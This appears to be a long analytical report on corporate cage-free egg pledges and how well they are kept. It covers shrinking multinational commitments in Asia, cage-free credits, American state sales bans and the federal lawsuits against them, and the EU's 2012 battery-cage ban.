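Nearly all these campaigns ask for regular progress figures, even those that accept a later deadline. Published figures are meant to reveal a shortfall while there is still time to fix it, let farmers see whether orders are coming, and give rivals and campaigners something to compare. A manager who has to publish a figure next March can also use that deadline to argue for buying the eggs this year.

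Companies that report tend to have better numbers, but this is weak evidence that reporting caused them, because struggling companies stop reporting. Reporting will also rise as a deadline approaches because more companies have finished and want the credit.

Several companies have published poor figures for years without much improvement. Wendy's reported that nearly all its eggs came from caged hens, yet it barely changed. Walmart has reported every year and is still only near 30% cage-free. Subway reported nothing for five years and then apparently completed its switch to cage-free eggs. Reporting isn't enough by itself, and a company that has decided to buy cage-free eggs can do so without reporting.

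A better test would follow companies that were forced to start publishing their progress and compare them with similar companies that published nothing. Ahold is the closest case, and its early figures are not encouraging. The cage-free share of its sales rose by four percentage points in 2025, the year of the protests, while the cage-free share of the whole American flock rose by about seven. One figure measures sales and the other hens, and Ahold's detailed reporting began only in March 2026, so we can't conclude much about the agreement from them. They do suggest that Ahold moved no faster than the market during the campaign.

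Demanding figures can backfire, because a company with no progress to show may find it easiest to delete the pledge from its website. MTY did something close to that when shareholders asked for details. Vox contacted more than half a dozen grocers about their progress in 2026, and only Target and Meijer replied. Target pointed to a report that didn't answer the questions, and Meijer said it was majority cage-free but wouldn't give a percentage. Publishing figures puts the most pressure on companies when someone is ready to protest about bad ones.

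### The price of a second campaign

The first campaigns took little effort, and in 2016 Safeway and Kroger each gave in within about two months. The Ahold campaign involved nine groups and lasted 15 months, a much larger effort for one company, though its organisers describe its size in protests, not dollars. Ahold had already made the promise twice, and it still kept its later deadline.

In 2016 Kroger could end a campaign by publishing a statement, but campaigners now want it to stop selling its cheapest eggs, which would cost it money every week. The argument that competitors are switching to cage-free eggs is also weaker now, because Walmart, Publix and Albertsons haven't finished switching either.

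Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that hundreds of companies were trying to break their pledges, and that the movement had fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide. If about 700 of the pledges due in 2025 were still unmet in early 2026, as the Alliance's figures suggest, each of its 84 member groups would have to win one repeat campaign a year for more than eight years. Many of those groups are small and all have other work, so they can't enforce the pledges one company at a time.

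Not every company needs a follow-up campaign. A commenter in *Cage free in the US*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, noted that Trader Joe's went cage-free without one. Campaigners can also draw on supporters from earlier campaigns. After The Humane League won its campaign against Carl's Jr., it asked the people who had signed that petition to write to Subway (The Humane League, 2025). The Carl's Jr. win still needed monitoring, since CKE Restaurants, which owns the chain, was on the Rotten Eggs list the following January.

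For most late companies, the decision to finish depends on how likely they think they are to be targeted. A well-known supermarket or burger chain has to take that risk seriously, especially after Ahold. A bakery or dairy company that uses eggs as an ingredient can reasonably guess that nobody will protest at its head office. Advocates seem to accept this and choose campaigns that would affect the most hens. Balk told Vox that the grocery sector was the main reason the United States was about 48% cage-free and not 80%, and supermarkets sell more than half of the country's eggs. A few more campaigns on the scale of Ahold's could reach most of the hens still in cages despite the American pledges, but hundreds of smaller companies would be left to decide for themselves whether to finish.

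## Worldwide pledges and the shortfall in Asia

Most of the pledges described so far covered one country or one continent, but some companies promised to stop using caged eggs everywhere they operate. The caterer Sodexo did so in July 2016, when it had more than 32,000 sites in 80 countries. Compassion in Food Business (2016) reported that the pledge covered shell and liquid eggs worldwide, with a deadline of 2025. Kraft Heinz followed in 2017. WATTAgNet's *Kraft Heinz commits to worldwide cage free egg supply* quoted a campaigner who welcomed the pledge because it included Asia and Africa. Unilever set the same 2025 deadline in 2018, and so did the hotel group Radisson in 2019.

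The table shows four multinationals' progress, by their own figures. The numbers for IHG, which owns Holiday Inn, come from its *2025 ESG Databook*, and Unilever's come from its *Animal Welfare 2024 Progress Report* (2024). Unilever's figures are for 2023, Kraft Heinz's for 2024 and IHG's for 2025.

| Company | What it counts | Richer markets | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHG | Hotels "aligned" with its egg standard | 99.2% in the United States | 0% in Greater China |
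| Sodexo | Eggs bought | 100% in 13 European countries | 0.4% of shell eggs in China |
| Kraft Heinz | Eggs bought | 66% in North America | 15% in Asia Pacific |
| Unilever | Eggs bought, in every form | 100% in Europe and North America | 7% in Asia and Oceania |

Kraft Heinz was a third short of its pledge even in North America. The other three companies had finished, or nearly finished, in the richer markets shown but had barely started in the Asian ones. Progress was also low in some other regions. Unilever had reached 28% in Latin America and 11% in the Middle East and Turkey, and only 4.5% of IHG's hotels in the Americas outside the United States and Canada met its standard.

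### How the pledges shrank

Unilever ended its worldwide pledge. *Unilever Unmasked* (Baptiste, 2026), an article for Mercy For Animals, quotes the company's 2025 sustainability report: "We will end our commitment to reach 100% cage free eggs globally". Unilever said its priority was to stay at 100% in North America and Europe, its biggest markets. It had promised to reach 100% in those two regions by 2020, and it did. The 2025 deadline extended that promise to its eggs worldwide, according to *Unilever joins global cage-free egg crusade* (Dairy Industries International, 2018), so Unilever dropped everything the later deadline had added.

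Campaigners protested in response outside Unilever's annual meeting and its London offices in May 2026. Food Manufacture's *Unilever’s global cage-free egg U-turn* (2026) reports a campaign estimate that the gaps leave 4.9 million hens in cages each year. But Baptiste gives 4.9 million as the number of hens in Unilever's entire supply and puts the caged ones at just over 2 million. Even the lower figure looks a little high, because Unilever's last published cage-free share, 68% in 2023, would leave about 1.6 million hens in cages.

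In September 2026, Kraft Heinz limited its pledge to its biggest markets. An earlier version of its *Animal Welfare* page had said "we are globally committed to purchasing only cage-free eggs or better" by 2025, and reported 64% worldwide for 2021. Unlike Unilever's narrowed pledge, Kraft Heinz's still covered a market where the company was far from meeting it in 2024.

Mondelēz International, which makes chocolate and biscuits, previously aimed for 100% cage-free eggs by 2025 everywhere except Russia, Ukraine and Vietnam, according to an earlier version of its *Cage-Free Eggs* page. It now aims for 2027 and has added China and Morocco to the exceptions. Its eggs in the United States and Canada became cage-free at the end of 2020.

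These changes surprised people who were following the pledges closely. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy counted both Kraft Heinz and Mondelēz among five American food manufacturers on track to finish by the end of the year. It may have meant mainly their largest markets, which would make the claim fair for Mondelēz. But the claim is hard to defend for Kraft Heinz, which had reached only 66% in North America the year before. When campaigners targeted Unilever, Foodservice Footprint's *Unilever cage-free eggs campaign* still named Kraft Heinz among the companies that compared well with Unilever.

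Sodexo's change is harder to spot because the target still reads the same. In its fiscal 2024 report, Sodexo said it was on track in countries that brought in 88% of its revenue, and that "local context impedes progress" in the rest. A year later, its *Universal Registration Document Fiscal 2025* still listed "100% cage-free shell and liquid eggs by 2025" as a key target. Further down, it extended the timeline to 2030 or 2035 for countries where cage-free supply is still developing. The 2025 deadline had once covered the whole world, but now it applied only to major markets. Anyone who read only the 2025 documents could easily think the later deadlines had been part of the plan from the start.

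Radisson Hotel Group (2019) promised cage-free eggs for its entire global portfolio by 2025 and public progress reports every year. It has since declined to set a new date where it sees no credible path to one. That makes Radisson the hardest of these companies to hold to account, because campaigners have no new deadline to check in those cases. By contrast, they can check in 2027 whether Mondelēz has met its new goal, and in 2030 and 2035 whether Sodexo has met its own.

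### What a global average hides

IHG's worldwide figure for 2025, 72.6%, is the share of its hotels that qualify rather than the share of its eggs that are cage-free. A hotel qualifies if it belongs to a brand for which IHG has adopted a cage-free or free-range standard, operates in a market that regulates cages, or serves no eggs.

Including hotels that serve no eggs is defensible, since they buy none from caged hens, but they provide no evidence of whether IHG has changed what its kitchens buy. The brand standard is a bigger problem, because a hotel counts as aligned once the standard applies to it, whichever eggs it buys. In Canada, the share of aligned hotels rose from 7.6% to 73.6% in a single year, after IHG introduced a new standard there. Hundreds of kitchens may have changed suppliers that year, but the figure would be the same if many of them had not.

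Sodexo's revenue figure leaves out even more, and the company chose the measure on which its gap looks smallest. Sodexo says it has reached or nearly reached 100% cage-free eggs in its major markets, which earn 88% of its revenue. Yet in fiscal 2025 the cage-free share was 87.4% for liquid eggs but only 37.3% for shell eggs, slightly lower than the year before. If Sodexo is right about its major markets, the remaining countries must buy well over half of its shell eggs while bringing in about an eighth of its revenue. Otherwise, the major markets are further from 100% than Sodexo suggests.

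Unilever at least published a regional table, but it is easy to misread. The last column, headed 2024, gives 27% for Asia and Oceania and 79% for the world. Those are targets from the company's roadmap, printed beside the actual results for 2023. The worldwide result fell from 72% to 68% in 2023. Unilever attributed the fall mostly to new businesses in regions where cage-free eggs are scarce, so the company was growing where it had made the least progress.

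Sinergia Animal, a campaign group that tracks pledges in Asia, found that 57 of 95 companies disclosed no verifiable progress there. Some of the 57 may be buying cage-free eggs without saying so, though probably not many. The Open Wing Alliance's 86% fulfilment rate for Asia is consistent with this finding because it covers only pledges due by 2024, and most of the big worldwide pledges were due in 2025.

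### Whether companies could have bought the eggs

Cage-free eggs are harder to buy in much of Asia. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that they can cost 80% to 300% more than caged eggs in developing markets, compared with roughly 20% to 35% more in the United States and 10% in Europe. China produces about 40% of the world's eggs, and only about a tenth of them come from cage-free farms. Sodexo also blames weak regulation and low awareness of cage-free farming, and lists 19 countries, from Algeria to Vietnam, where it is still trying to understand the market and find suppliers.

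A multinational can also be a small customer in each of these countries. Unilever's chief procurement officer said in 2018 that the company was not one of the largest egg buyers, and Mondelēz says it has "limited influence" over the market for egg products. Baptiste puts Unilever's total at more than 1.3 billion eggs a year, about two-thirds of what McDonald's uses in the United States. But McDonald's could convert its eggs through one supplier in one country. Unilever's remaining caged eggs, perhaps 400 million a year, are spread over several continents. Many of them presumably reach its factories as liquid or powder, so processors would have to handle the cage-free replacements separately from caged eggs.

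Loretta Piare of the Open Wing Alliance accepted in her interview with Food Manufacture that production differs greatly between regions, but said multinationals should help their suppliers convert and absorb the cost. She also accused Unilever of a "complete lack of progress" outside Europe and the United States. That goes too far, because Unilever had reported 28% in Latin America and 100% in Africa, and had hired a consultancy, Global Food Partners, to draw up plans with its Asian suppliers.

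Other companies have done better. Open Philanthropy singled out the hotel groups Hilton and Accor for good progress on their worldwide pledges, though it gave no figures. They are useful counterexamples because they are in the same business as IHG and Radisson. Best Western reported that its cage-free share in regions such as Asia and Latin America had risen from 40% to 70%, according to *Global Animal Welfare Progress With Best Western Hotels*, an account of the Open Wing Alliance's announcement on the travel site Chris Cruises. Lagardère Travel Retail reached 62% in Asia with physical eggs.

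Local buyers can also complete the switch to cage-free eggs. The Thai hotel group Chatrium began switching its shell eggs in 2024 and finished by February 2026, according to Sinergia Animal's *Chatrium Hospitality Shifts to 100% Cage-Free Eggs in Thailand* (2026). But Chatrium buys about 1.4 million eggs a year, the output of fewer than 5,000 hens. One modest farm could supply that, so the example doesn't show that Unilever could have replaced hundreds of millions of eggs in the same time. Compassion in World Farming says almost 70% of hotels in Thailand have cage-free commitments, according to FarmingUK's *Animal welfare charity hits out as Unilever drops cage-free commitment*, but that figure doesn't show how many hotels have kept them.

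China is the hardest case, and companies' cage-free shares there are low even by local standards. About 10% of Chinese eggs are cage-free, but only 0.4% of the shell eggs Sodexo buys there are. This is probably because many of China's cage-free eggs come from small farms that can't supply a large caterer, or sell at a premium that Sodexo's clients won't pay. But big Chinese producers are now investing in large cage-free farms, as are producers in Brazil and Malaysia, according to Open Philanthropy, and they will need customers for those eggs.

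The shortage is a fair explanation for missing 100% in Asia by 2025, but a much weaker one for being at 0% or 7%. It was also known when the companies made their promises. In its 2016 announcement, Sodexo mentioned how much farming practices differ around the world and gave itself nine years to deal with those differences.

### Paying for cage-free eggs elsewhere

Cage-free credits, also called impact incentives, are meant for places where a company can't get enough cage-free eggs. The company works out how many caged eggs it still uses there and buys certificates for the same number of eggs laid on cage-free farms elsewhere. The farmer gets extra money for keeping hens out of cages and sells the actual eggs to another customer. The company keeps using caged eggs but counts the certificates towards its pledge.

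Lagardère covers 38% of the eggs it uses in Asia this way, so an omelette at one of its Asian airport restaurants may still be made with eggs from caged hens.

The argument for counting this as a kept promise is that a hen benefits just as much from a barn whether her eggs go to Lagardère or to a market stall. If the 38 credits pay for 38 eggs that would otherwise have come from cages, the company has done as much good as if it had bought all 100 of its eggs cage-free. It can also start immediately, without waiting for a supplier in every country, and the money gives farmers a reason to build barns in places where few buyers will pay the premium.

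That argument fails if the farm was already cage-free and would have stayed that way without the credits. In that case, Lagardère's payment is a bonus for the farmer, and only the 62 physical eggs have changed anything. The same barn could also count toward two pledges, if the customer who buys the actual eggs counts them as cage-free too. A credible scheme has to prevent this double counting, and someone has to check that it does. Credits are also easier to abandon than a supply contract, because each purchase covers a certain number of eggs. The company has to keep buying credits, and it can stop without changing anything in its kitchens.

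Lagardère promised to source only cage-free eggs, but 38% of the eggs it buys in Asia don't meet that pledge. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) called this "full global fulfillment", which is generous. Credits may serve the pledge's purpose, but they don't satisfy its wording. A tracker that counts them should at least show the physical share separately, as Lagardère did, because otherwise a company could in principle reach 100% without changing a single supplier.

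Campaigners seem willing to accept credits as part of a settlement. When the Alliance paused its campaign against Best Western, it said it expected the chain to publish a roadmap and complete a purchase of credits by 1 April 2026. That is a reasonable bargain if the company would otherwise abandon its pledge in Asia.

Unilever had the same option. In its 2024 report, it said it was putting physical eggs first and planned to use credits where it couldn't get them. It then ended the worldwide pledge, citing supply challenges. Credits for several hundred million eggs a year might have been expensive or in short supply. But Unilever had already identified a way to reach 100% that didn't require cage-free farms in every country, so a shortage of local eggs can't be the whole reason it ended the pledge.

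## American state laws that ban the sale of caged eggs

Unilever ended its worldwide pledge with a sentence in a sustainability report. California supermarkets cannot exempt themselves this way, because state law forbids them to sell eggs from caged hens whether or not they ever pledged to stop. A sales ban like California's applies wherever the hens live, whereas a production ban covers only farms inside the state, so shops there can still sell caged eggs from other states.

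| | Production ban | Sales ban | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Farms in the state | Anyone selling eggs in the state | The company that made it |
| Who checks | State officials | State officials, mostly through farm certificates | Usually the company itself |
| Penalty | Set by law | Set by law | Bad publicity |
| Who can end it | Legislators, voters or courts | The same, or Congress | The company |

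CBS News' *Trump administration sues Michigan over cage-free egg production law* describes a typical sales ban. Any business that sells shell eggs in Michigan must make sure its supplier follows the cage-free rules, even if the farm is in another state. The law exempts farms with fewer than 3,000 hens. It also doesn't apply to liquid or cooked eggs, so a Michigan bakery can still use liquid eggs from caged hens. California's law does cover liquid eggs, but not eggs already cooked into another food. A full cage-free pledge covers shell, liquid and cooked eggs, so the laws apply to fewer kinds of egg than the pledges do, although they bind more sellers.

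Enforcement is complicated because nobody can tell from an egg how the hen lived. Michigan has made that point in court, according to National Law Review's *Michigan Argues for Dismissal of DOJ Lawsuit Challenging Cage-Free Egg Law* (2026). Officials have to check the farm or its paperwork, and California requires suppliers to hold a certificate from the state or an approved inspector. Under California's 2010 law, a seller breaks the law only if it "knows or should have known" that the eggs came from an illegal farm, which protects a grocer whose supplier lied.

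Breaking California's current law is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail. The fine is trivial for a national chain, but supermarkets obey the law, probably because a prosecution would be embarrassing and their competitors must follow the same rule. Kroger, which says its customers aren't ready to give up caged eggs, sells none in the states that ban them, according to Open Philanthropy.

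### Seven states or eleven

Counts of these laws vary because people mix the two kinds of ban. Open Philanthropy counted seven states in mid-2025, while Faunalytics counts ten and adds Ohio as a partial case.

| State | What the law covers | When the cage-free rule began |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sales and farms | January 2022 |
| Massachusetts | Sales and farms | January 2022 |
| Nevada | Sales and farms | January 2024, suspended for 120 days in 2025 |
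| Oregon | Sales and farms | January 2024 |
| Washington | Sales and farms | January 2024 |
| Colorado | Sales and farms | January 2025 |
| Michigan | Sales and farms | January 2025 |
| Arizona | Sales and farms | Delayed in 2025, struck down in November 2026 |
| Utah | Farms only | January 2025 |
| Rhode Island | Farms only | July 2026 |
| Ohio | New farms only | No cage-free rule for existing farms |

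The first seven rows list the sales bans in force, which are the laws that matter to a supermarket. Counts of ten states also include Arizona, Utah and Rhode Island. Counts of nine probably leave out Rhode Island, whose rule began last. CBS News lists Ohio among the states with cage-free laws, but this is misleading because Ohio only stops new farms from installing battery cages.

### Proposition 12 in the Supreme Court

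In 2008 California voters passed Proposition 2, which required the state's own farmers to give hens more room. That alone would have left them competing with cheaper caged eggs from other states, and in 2010 the legislature extended the standard to all shell eggs sold in California. Both rules took effect in January 2015, but they still allowed larger cages. Proposition 12, passed in 2018, banned cages for hens and set space rules for breeding pigs and for calves raised for veal.

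Pork producers brought the main challenge, because California raises few pigs and buys most of its pork from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, they argued that the law in effect let Californians regulate farms in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long held that this limits how much a single state can burden that trade.

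In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. According to Capital Press' *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California egg rules* (2025), the majority reasoned that California treated its own producers and outside producers alike, and that effects beyond a state's borders, which almost every state law has, weren't enough to stop a state from deciding which ordinary goods its shops could sell. The dissenting justices would have let the producers try to prove that the burden on interstate trade was too great.

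The case concerned pork, but every egg sales ban depends on the same principle. Opponents have since tried other arguments. Iowa's pork producers claimed that California had deliberately discriminated against out-of-state producers, and lost in the appeals court. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear their case, according to DTN's *Trump DOJ Targets California Egg Laws* (2025). The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted that Justice Kavanaugh would have taken it. The New Lede's *Court narrows meat industry lawsuit over California’s animal welfare law* reports that in 2026 a federal judge let the meatpacker Triumph Foods continue with one narrow claim, about an exception for certain slaughterhouses. That claim also concerns pork, and even a win for Triumph would probably not affect the egg rules.

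### Nevada, Arizona and the price of eggs

When egg prices reached their record in early 2025, two governors relaxed their states' bans, as several supermarkets had relaxed their pledges. Nevada's Republican governor suspended his state's ban for 120 days, and Arizona's Democratic governor delayed hers by seven years.

Hickman's, Arizona's big egg producer, had backed cage-free legislation to head off a stricter ballot measure, but the state adopted the requirement as an agriculture department rule instead of a statute, which made it legally weak from the start. On 2 November 2026, Judge Scott Blaney struck the rule down, rejecting the department's claim that it had broad authority to regulate such matters (Fischer, 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*). Unless the state wins on appeal or passes a statute, Arizona's shops can sell caged eggs indefinitely.

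Politicians also give way under pressure, though less often than companies did. Of the eight states that had sales bans in early 2025, six kept them through the worst egg shortage in years, while companies kept only about a third of the pledges due that year. Nevada suspended its ban but set an end date for the suspension.

The governors' reasoning deserves some sympathy. In the worst weeks, cage-free eggs cost far more than caged ones, and shoppers in a state with a ban couldn't switch to the cheaper eggs. USDA (2025) complained that Californians were "forced to buy more expensive eggs", and the complaint was fair for that winter.

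The bans are a much weaker explanation of national prices. Prices set a record in January 2023, before five of the seven bans began, and by April 2026, with all seven in force, they had fallen to less than half that level. Both movements fit bird flu rather than the bans. The Justice Department has also blamed the egg companies. In July 2026, it and more than a dozen states proposed a settlement with three major producers over claims that the companies had coordinated to raise prices between June 2022 and March 2025, according to CBS News' *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production* (2026).

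Judging by Target's prices in Michigan and Chicago, the bans seem to cost shoppers little in calmer markets. Straight Arrow News' *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* (2026) reports that the pork industry cites a North Dakota State University study, which found that prices of products covered by Proposition 12 had risen nearly 20% in California. Critics reply that about 27% of producers already comply without much disruption to the market, but that doesn't address the claim about prices. The 20% figure comes from a dispute over pork, so it is weak evidence about egg prices. A good estimate for eggs would compare ban states with their neighbours before and after each ban began, and separate out the months when bird flu was reducing flocks.

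### The Justice Department's lawsuits

On 9 July 2025, nine days after the Supreme Court declined to hear the Iowa producers' case, the Justice Department sued California. It relied on the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970, which governs the inspection, labelling and packaging of eggs and bars states from adding their own requirements on egg quality or condition. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued that California's housing rules imposed such requirements and were therefore void.

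California's defenders answer that the Act covers eggs, not the barns that the state's rules regulate. They can also point out that the first Trump administration's Solicitor General argued in 2018 that the Act did not override California's 2010 law, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*. The government's best reply is that California justified its sales rules partly as protection for people who eat eggs, which makes them look more like rules about food quality. That reply is weaker against Michigan, which has defended its own law purely as a housing standard.

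No judge has yet decided who is right about the Act. The argument so far has been over standing, the requirement that whoever sues must show that the law harms them. In March 2026 Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the California suit because the federal government had not described any such harm, as Law & Crime's *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules* reported. He let the government refile, and it did so two weeks later. On 2 October he refused to dismiss the new version. *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he also let California appeal immediately, because there was real room for disagreement about standing.

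A conflicting ruling came within a week. On 7 October, Judge Jane Beckering dismissed for lack of standing a similar case that the Justice Department had brought against Michigan in January. She wrote that the mere existence of an invalid state law would not injure the federal government. Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026) describes the California suit as dismissed too, but only the earlier version of that suit was dismissed. The Michigan case may also come back, since Konnath's *Trump Admin Challenge To Mich. Egg Rules Tossed For Now* (2026) reports that Beckering left the government free to file an amended complaint.

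These suits threaten the sales bans more than the pork producers' cases did. If an appeals court accepts the government's reading of the Act, every state's ban on caged shell eggs could be challenged on the same grounds.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by overriding the states. Republicans introduced a bill to do so in 2023, soon after the Supreme Court's decision, and reintroduced it in July 2025 as the Save Our Bacon Act. It would stop states from imposing their livestock-housing standards on animals raised elsewhere. The House of Representatives included the measure in its farm bill, a large package of federal food and farm policy, and passed the package 224 to 200 in April 2026.

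The Senate has been less willing to pass the override. In June one of the measure's main sponsors, Roger Marshall of Kansas, withdrew his support. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own farm bill in September without the override, though senators could still add it on the floor, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). The bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans hold 53 seats. The committee's Republican chairman has said he doubts that any Democrat would vote for a bill containing the override.

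Moynihan wrote on 30 November that Republicans had less than three weeks left to pass a farm bill (*‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026).

The override might not apply to eggs even if it passed. News reports say its supporters want to nullify Proposition 12 and the Massachusetts law, which both cover hens. But *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* (2026), a campaign page against the override, describes the clause as protecting the sale of meat. The override's supporters are mostly pork producers, whose complaint is about pigs. The Secretary of Agriculture, Brooke Rollins, has separately pressed Congress to abolish the state bans on caged eggs.

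### Dividing the credit between laws and pledges

The seven states with sales bans in force have about 78 million people, or 23% of Americans. If they eat eggs at the average rate, feeding them takes 23% of the national flock, or about 70 million of the 306.5 million hens it had at the end of 2025.

Seventy million hens is too high an estimate of what the laws require, because they exempt many eggs used in processed food. About 31% of American eggs go to plants that break them, based on USDA's count for 2025 and a yield of 300 eggs per hen. Excluding all of these eggs lowers the estimate to about 48 million hens. Since California's law covers some liquid eggs, the true figure is between 48 and 70 million.

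| | Shell eggs only | Every egg eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hens needed to supply the seven states | 48 million | 70 million |
| As a share of all cage-free hens at the end of 2025 (140.5 million) | 34% | 50% |
| Hens in those states' supply already cage-free ten years earlier, at 13% | 6 million | 9 million |
| Growth the laws could account for | 42 million | 61 million |
| As a share of total cage-free growth (about 100 million) | 42% | 61% |

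By this rough estimate, the laws could account for about half of the growth in cage-free hens over the decade. The other half supplied people and products that no sales ban covered. Pledges must explain much of that half, along with shoppers who chose cage-free or organic eggs.

State laws now account for a larger share of the growth in cage-free hens than they used to. The five bans that began in 2024 and 2025 cover about 9% of Americans, and supplying them with eggs takes between 20 and 28 million hens. The cage-free flock grew by 29 million between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. Some of the eggs sold in those states were already cage-free, so the new bans can't explain all of that growth, but they could easily explain more than half. Most company pledges were due in those years, yet the bans may have led to more cage-free hens than all the remaining pledges did.

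The state laws also account for very little of the shortfall. USDA estimated that the laws and pledges together would require about two-thirds of the flock to be cage-free, or just over 200 million hens at the flock's present size. Supermarkets in the ban states appear to sell only cage-free eggs. If the laws are being obeyed, unmet pledges account for nearly all of the shortfall of roughly 60 million hens.

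The hens covered by state laws overlap with those covered by company pledges. A McDonald's in Los Angeles, for example, buys cage-free eggs both because the company promised to and because the state requires it. Estimated by population, about 1.5 million of the hens that supply McDonald's are covered by both. Either the law or the pledge alone would presumably keep them out of cages. The table credits all of them to the law, so the law's share is a maximum. The same hens could instead be credited to the pledge.

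Laws and pledges also reinforced each other. A farmer who doubts that Walmart will order cage-free eggs can still build a cage-free barn to supply California, and can sell its eggs to any buyer. A legislator proposing a ban in 2019 could point out that the state's biggest grocers had already promised to stop selling caged eggs. No calculation from flock sizes can separate these effects. The 44-country study that Faunalytics describes gives only an average across countries, so it can't separate them for the United States either.

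### Farmers who defend the bans and companies that stop at them

Egg farmers fought many of the early welfare laws, but some of those who have converted now defend them. When the Justice Department sued California, the Association of California Egg Farmers joined the case on the state's side. In Michigan, Nancy Barr, the director of the poultry farmers' association, welcomed Beckering's ruling. Her members had spent "millions and millions of dollars" converting their barns, and without the ban they would have to compete with farms that hadn't converted.

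The same alliance has formed over pork. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, gets about 5% more for pigs sold into California. He opposes the override in the farm bill because he could lose that market.

A sales ban gives some businesses a financial interest in keeping it and a legal case they can join. A pledge gives farmers no comparable protection unless a contract backs it. This difference may be one reason the bans survived the 2025 price rise better than the pledges did.

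A supermarket that meant to keep its pledge would have a similar interest in a ban, because it would no longer lose customers to rivals selling cheaper caged eggs. Walmart or Kroger could show that it was sincere by asking states without a ban to pass one.

Some companies have instead limited their commitment to what the law requires, as Chick-fil-A now does. Most of Walmart's progress may also be due to state law. Cage-free eggs made up 30.4% of its egg sales in its latest financial year, and 23% of Americans live in states where it can't sell any other kind. If its egg sales were distributed across states in proportion to population, only about 7 of those 30 percentage points would come from states that allow caged eggs, and about one in ten eggs it sold there would be cage-free.

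Walmart's stores aren't distributed exactly like the population, so the real figure could be noticeably higher or lower. Kroger is even harder to judge from outside. It owns large chains in California, Colorado and the Pacific Northwest, so the law may have required an even larger part of its 43.3%. Either company could clear this up by publishing its cage-free share for the states that have no ban.

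## The European Union's 2012 ban on battery cages

The European Union gave egg farms more than twelve years to stop using battery cages, whereas California gave its farms about three years to stop using cages altogether. About half of the EU's member states still weren't ready by the deadline, but they couldn't drop the obligation the way a company can drop a pledge. Sixteen months after the deadline, only two countries were still breaking the law, and both later complied.

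### What the directive banned and allowed

Like Utah's law, the EU's Directive 1999/74/EC of 19 July 1999 is a production ban. As a directive, it binds governments rather than farms. Each member state had until 1 January 2002 to write it into national law, with penalties, and then had to enforce it on its own farmers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks on the governments and can sue them.

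From 1 January 2003, the European Union banned building battery cages or bringing them into use for the first time. From 1 January 2012, it banned keeping laying hens in them. Farms with fewer than 350 hens were exempt. Enriched cages stayed legal with no end date, and member states could set stricter rules.

The 2003 ban on installing new battery cages probably accounts for much of the compliance with the 2012 ban. By 2012 the newest legal battery cage was nine years old, and farmers who replaced worn-out cages after 2003 had to buy housing that would still be legal after the deadline. Few of the American pledges had an intermediate step.

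Even with the long notice, countries did not make steady progress. In 2003 the Commission decided to sue Austria, Belgium, Greece and Italy for failing to put the directive into national law, according to Just Food's *Four countries taken to court over welfare of laying hens*. Five years later the Commission found that producers in most member states had made "very little progress" towards enriched cages or cage-free barns, according to a European Parliament summary. In April 2011 more than a third of the EU's hens were still in cages that would become illegal nine months later, according to a Reuters report carried in eFeedLink's *Thirteen EU countries face possible cage ban charges* (2012).

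Spain asked for an extension to 2014, according to de Brún's written question to the Commission, *Eggs from 'conventional cages'* (2011). The Commission refused, and John Dalli, the commissioner in charge, told farm ministers in November 2011 that he would give no country more time, according to Agence Europe's *Laying hens* (2011). The European Parliament had also opposed a delay a year earlier, arguing that it would penalise producers who had already invested.

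### The countries that missed the date

Poultry World's *14 EU member states fail to meet hen welfare deadline* (2012) lists the countries that missed the deadline as Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania and Spain. Other accounts give the number as 13, because the Commission sent its first legal letters to all of these except Malta.

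Dalli had predicted that more than 51 million hens would still be in illegal cages on 1 January. Later that month the Commission put the number at around 46 million out of 363 million, or 13%, according to Compassion in World Farming (2012). If that figure and the one from April 2011 are both right, farmers stopped using battery cages for about 75 million hens in the last nine months. Companies with pledges due in 2025 show no sign of a comparable rush. Some of the apparent drop may only reflect late reporting, though, because several governments had not given the Commission any data by October 2011.

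The number then stopped falling for a while. ARC2020's *12 EU States fail to comply with hen welfare standards* reports that nearly five months after the ban, the Commission counted close to 50 million hens, or one in seven, still in battery cages. Farmers are unlikely to have moved hens back into these cages, so the Commission had probably received better counts. But the first legal letters had clearly not yet led farmers to move many hens out.

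### From formal notices to the Court of Justice

When a government breaks EU law, the Commission first sends a letter of formal notice. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a "reasoned opinion", which is a final warning. The government had two months to respond to each, and after that the Commission could go to the Court of Justice.

| Date | Step | Countries still late |
|---|---|---|
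| 14 November 2011 | Dalli refuses any extension | 11 expected |
| 26 January 2012 | Letters of formal notice | 13 |
| April 2012 | The two months to reply have passed | 12 |
| 21 June 2012 | Reasoned opinions | 10 |
| 25 April 2013 | Decision to take Greece and Italy to court | 2 |

The European Commission's *Commission urges 13 Member States to implement ban on laying hen cages* (2012) describes the January letters. Only Romania had complied by April, according to Agence Europe's *Laying hens* (2012). By June Bulgaria and Latvia were also off the list of non-compliant states, and the European Commission (2012) sent its final warning to the other ten. The European Commission's *Commission refers Greece and Italy to Court for failure to enforce ban* (2013) announced the lawsuits ten months later.

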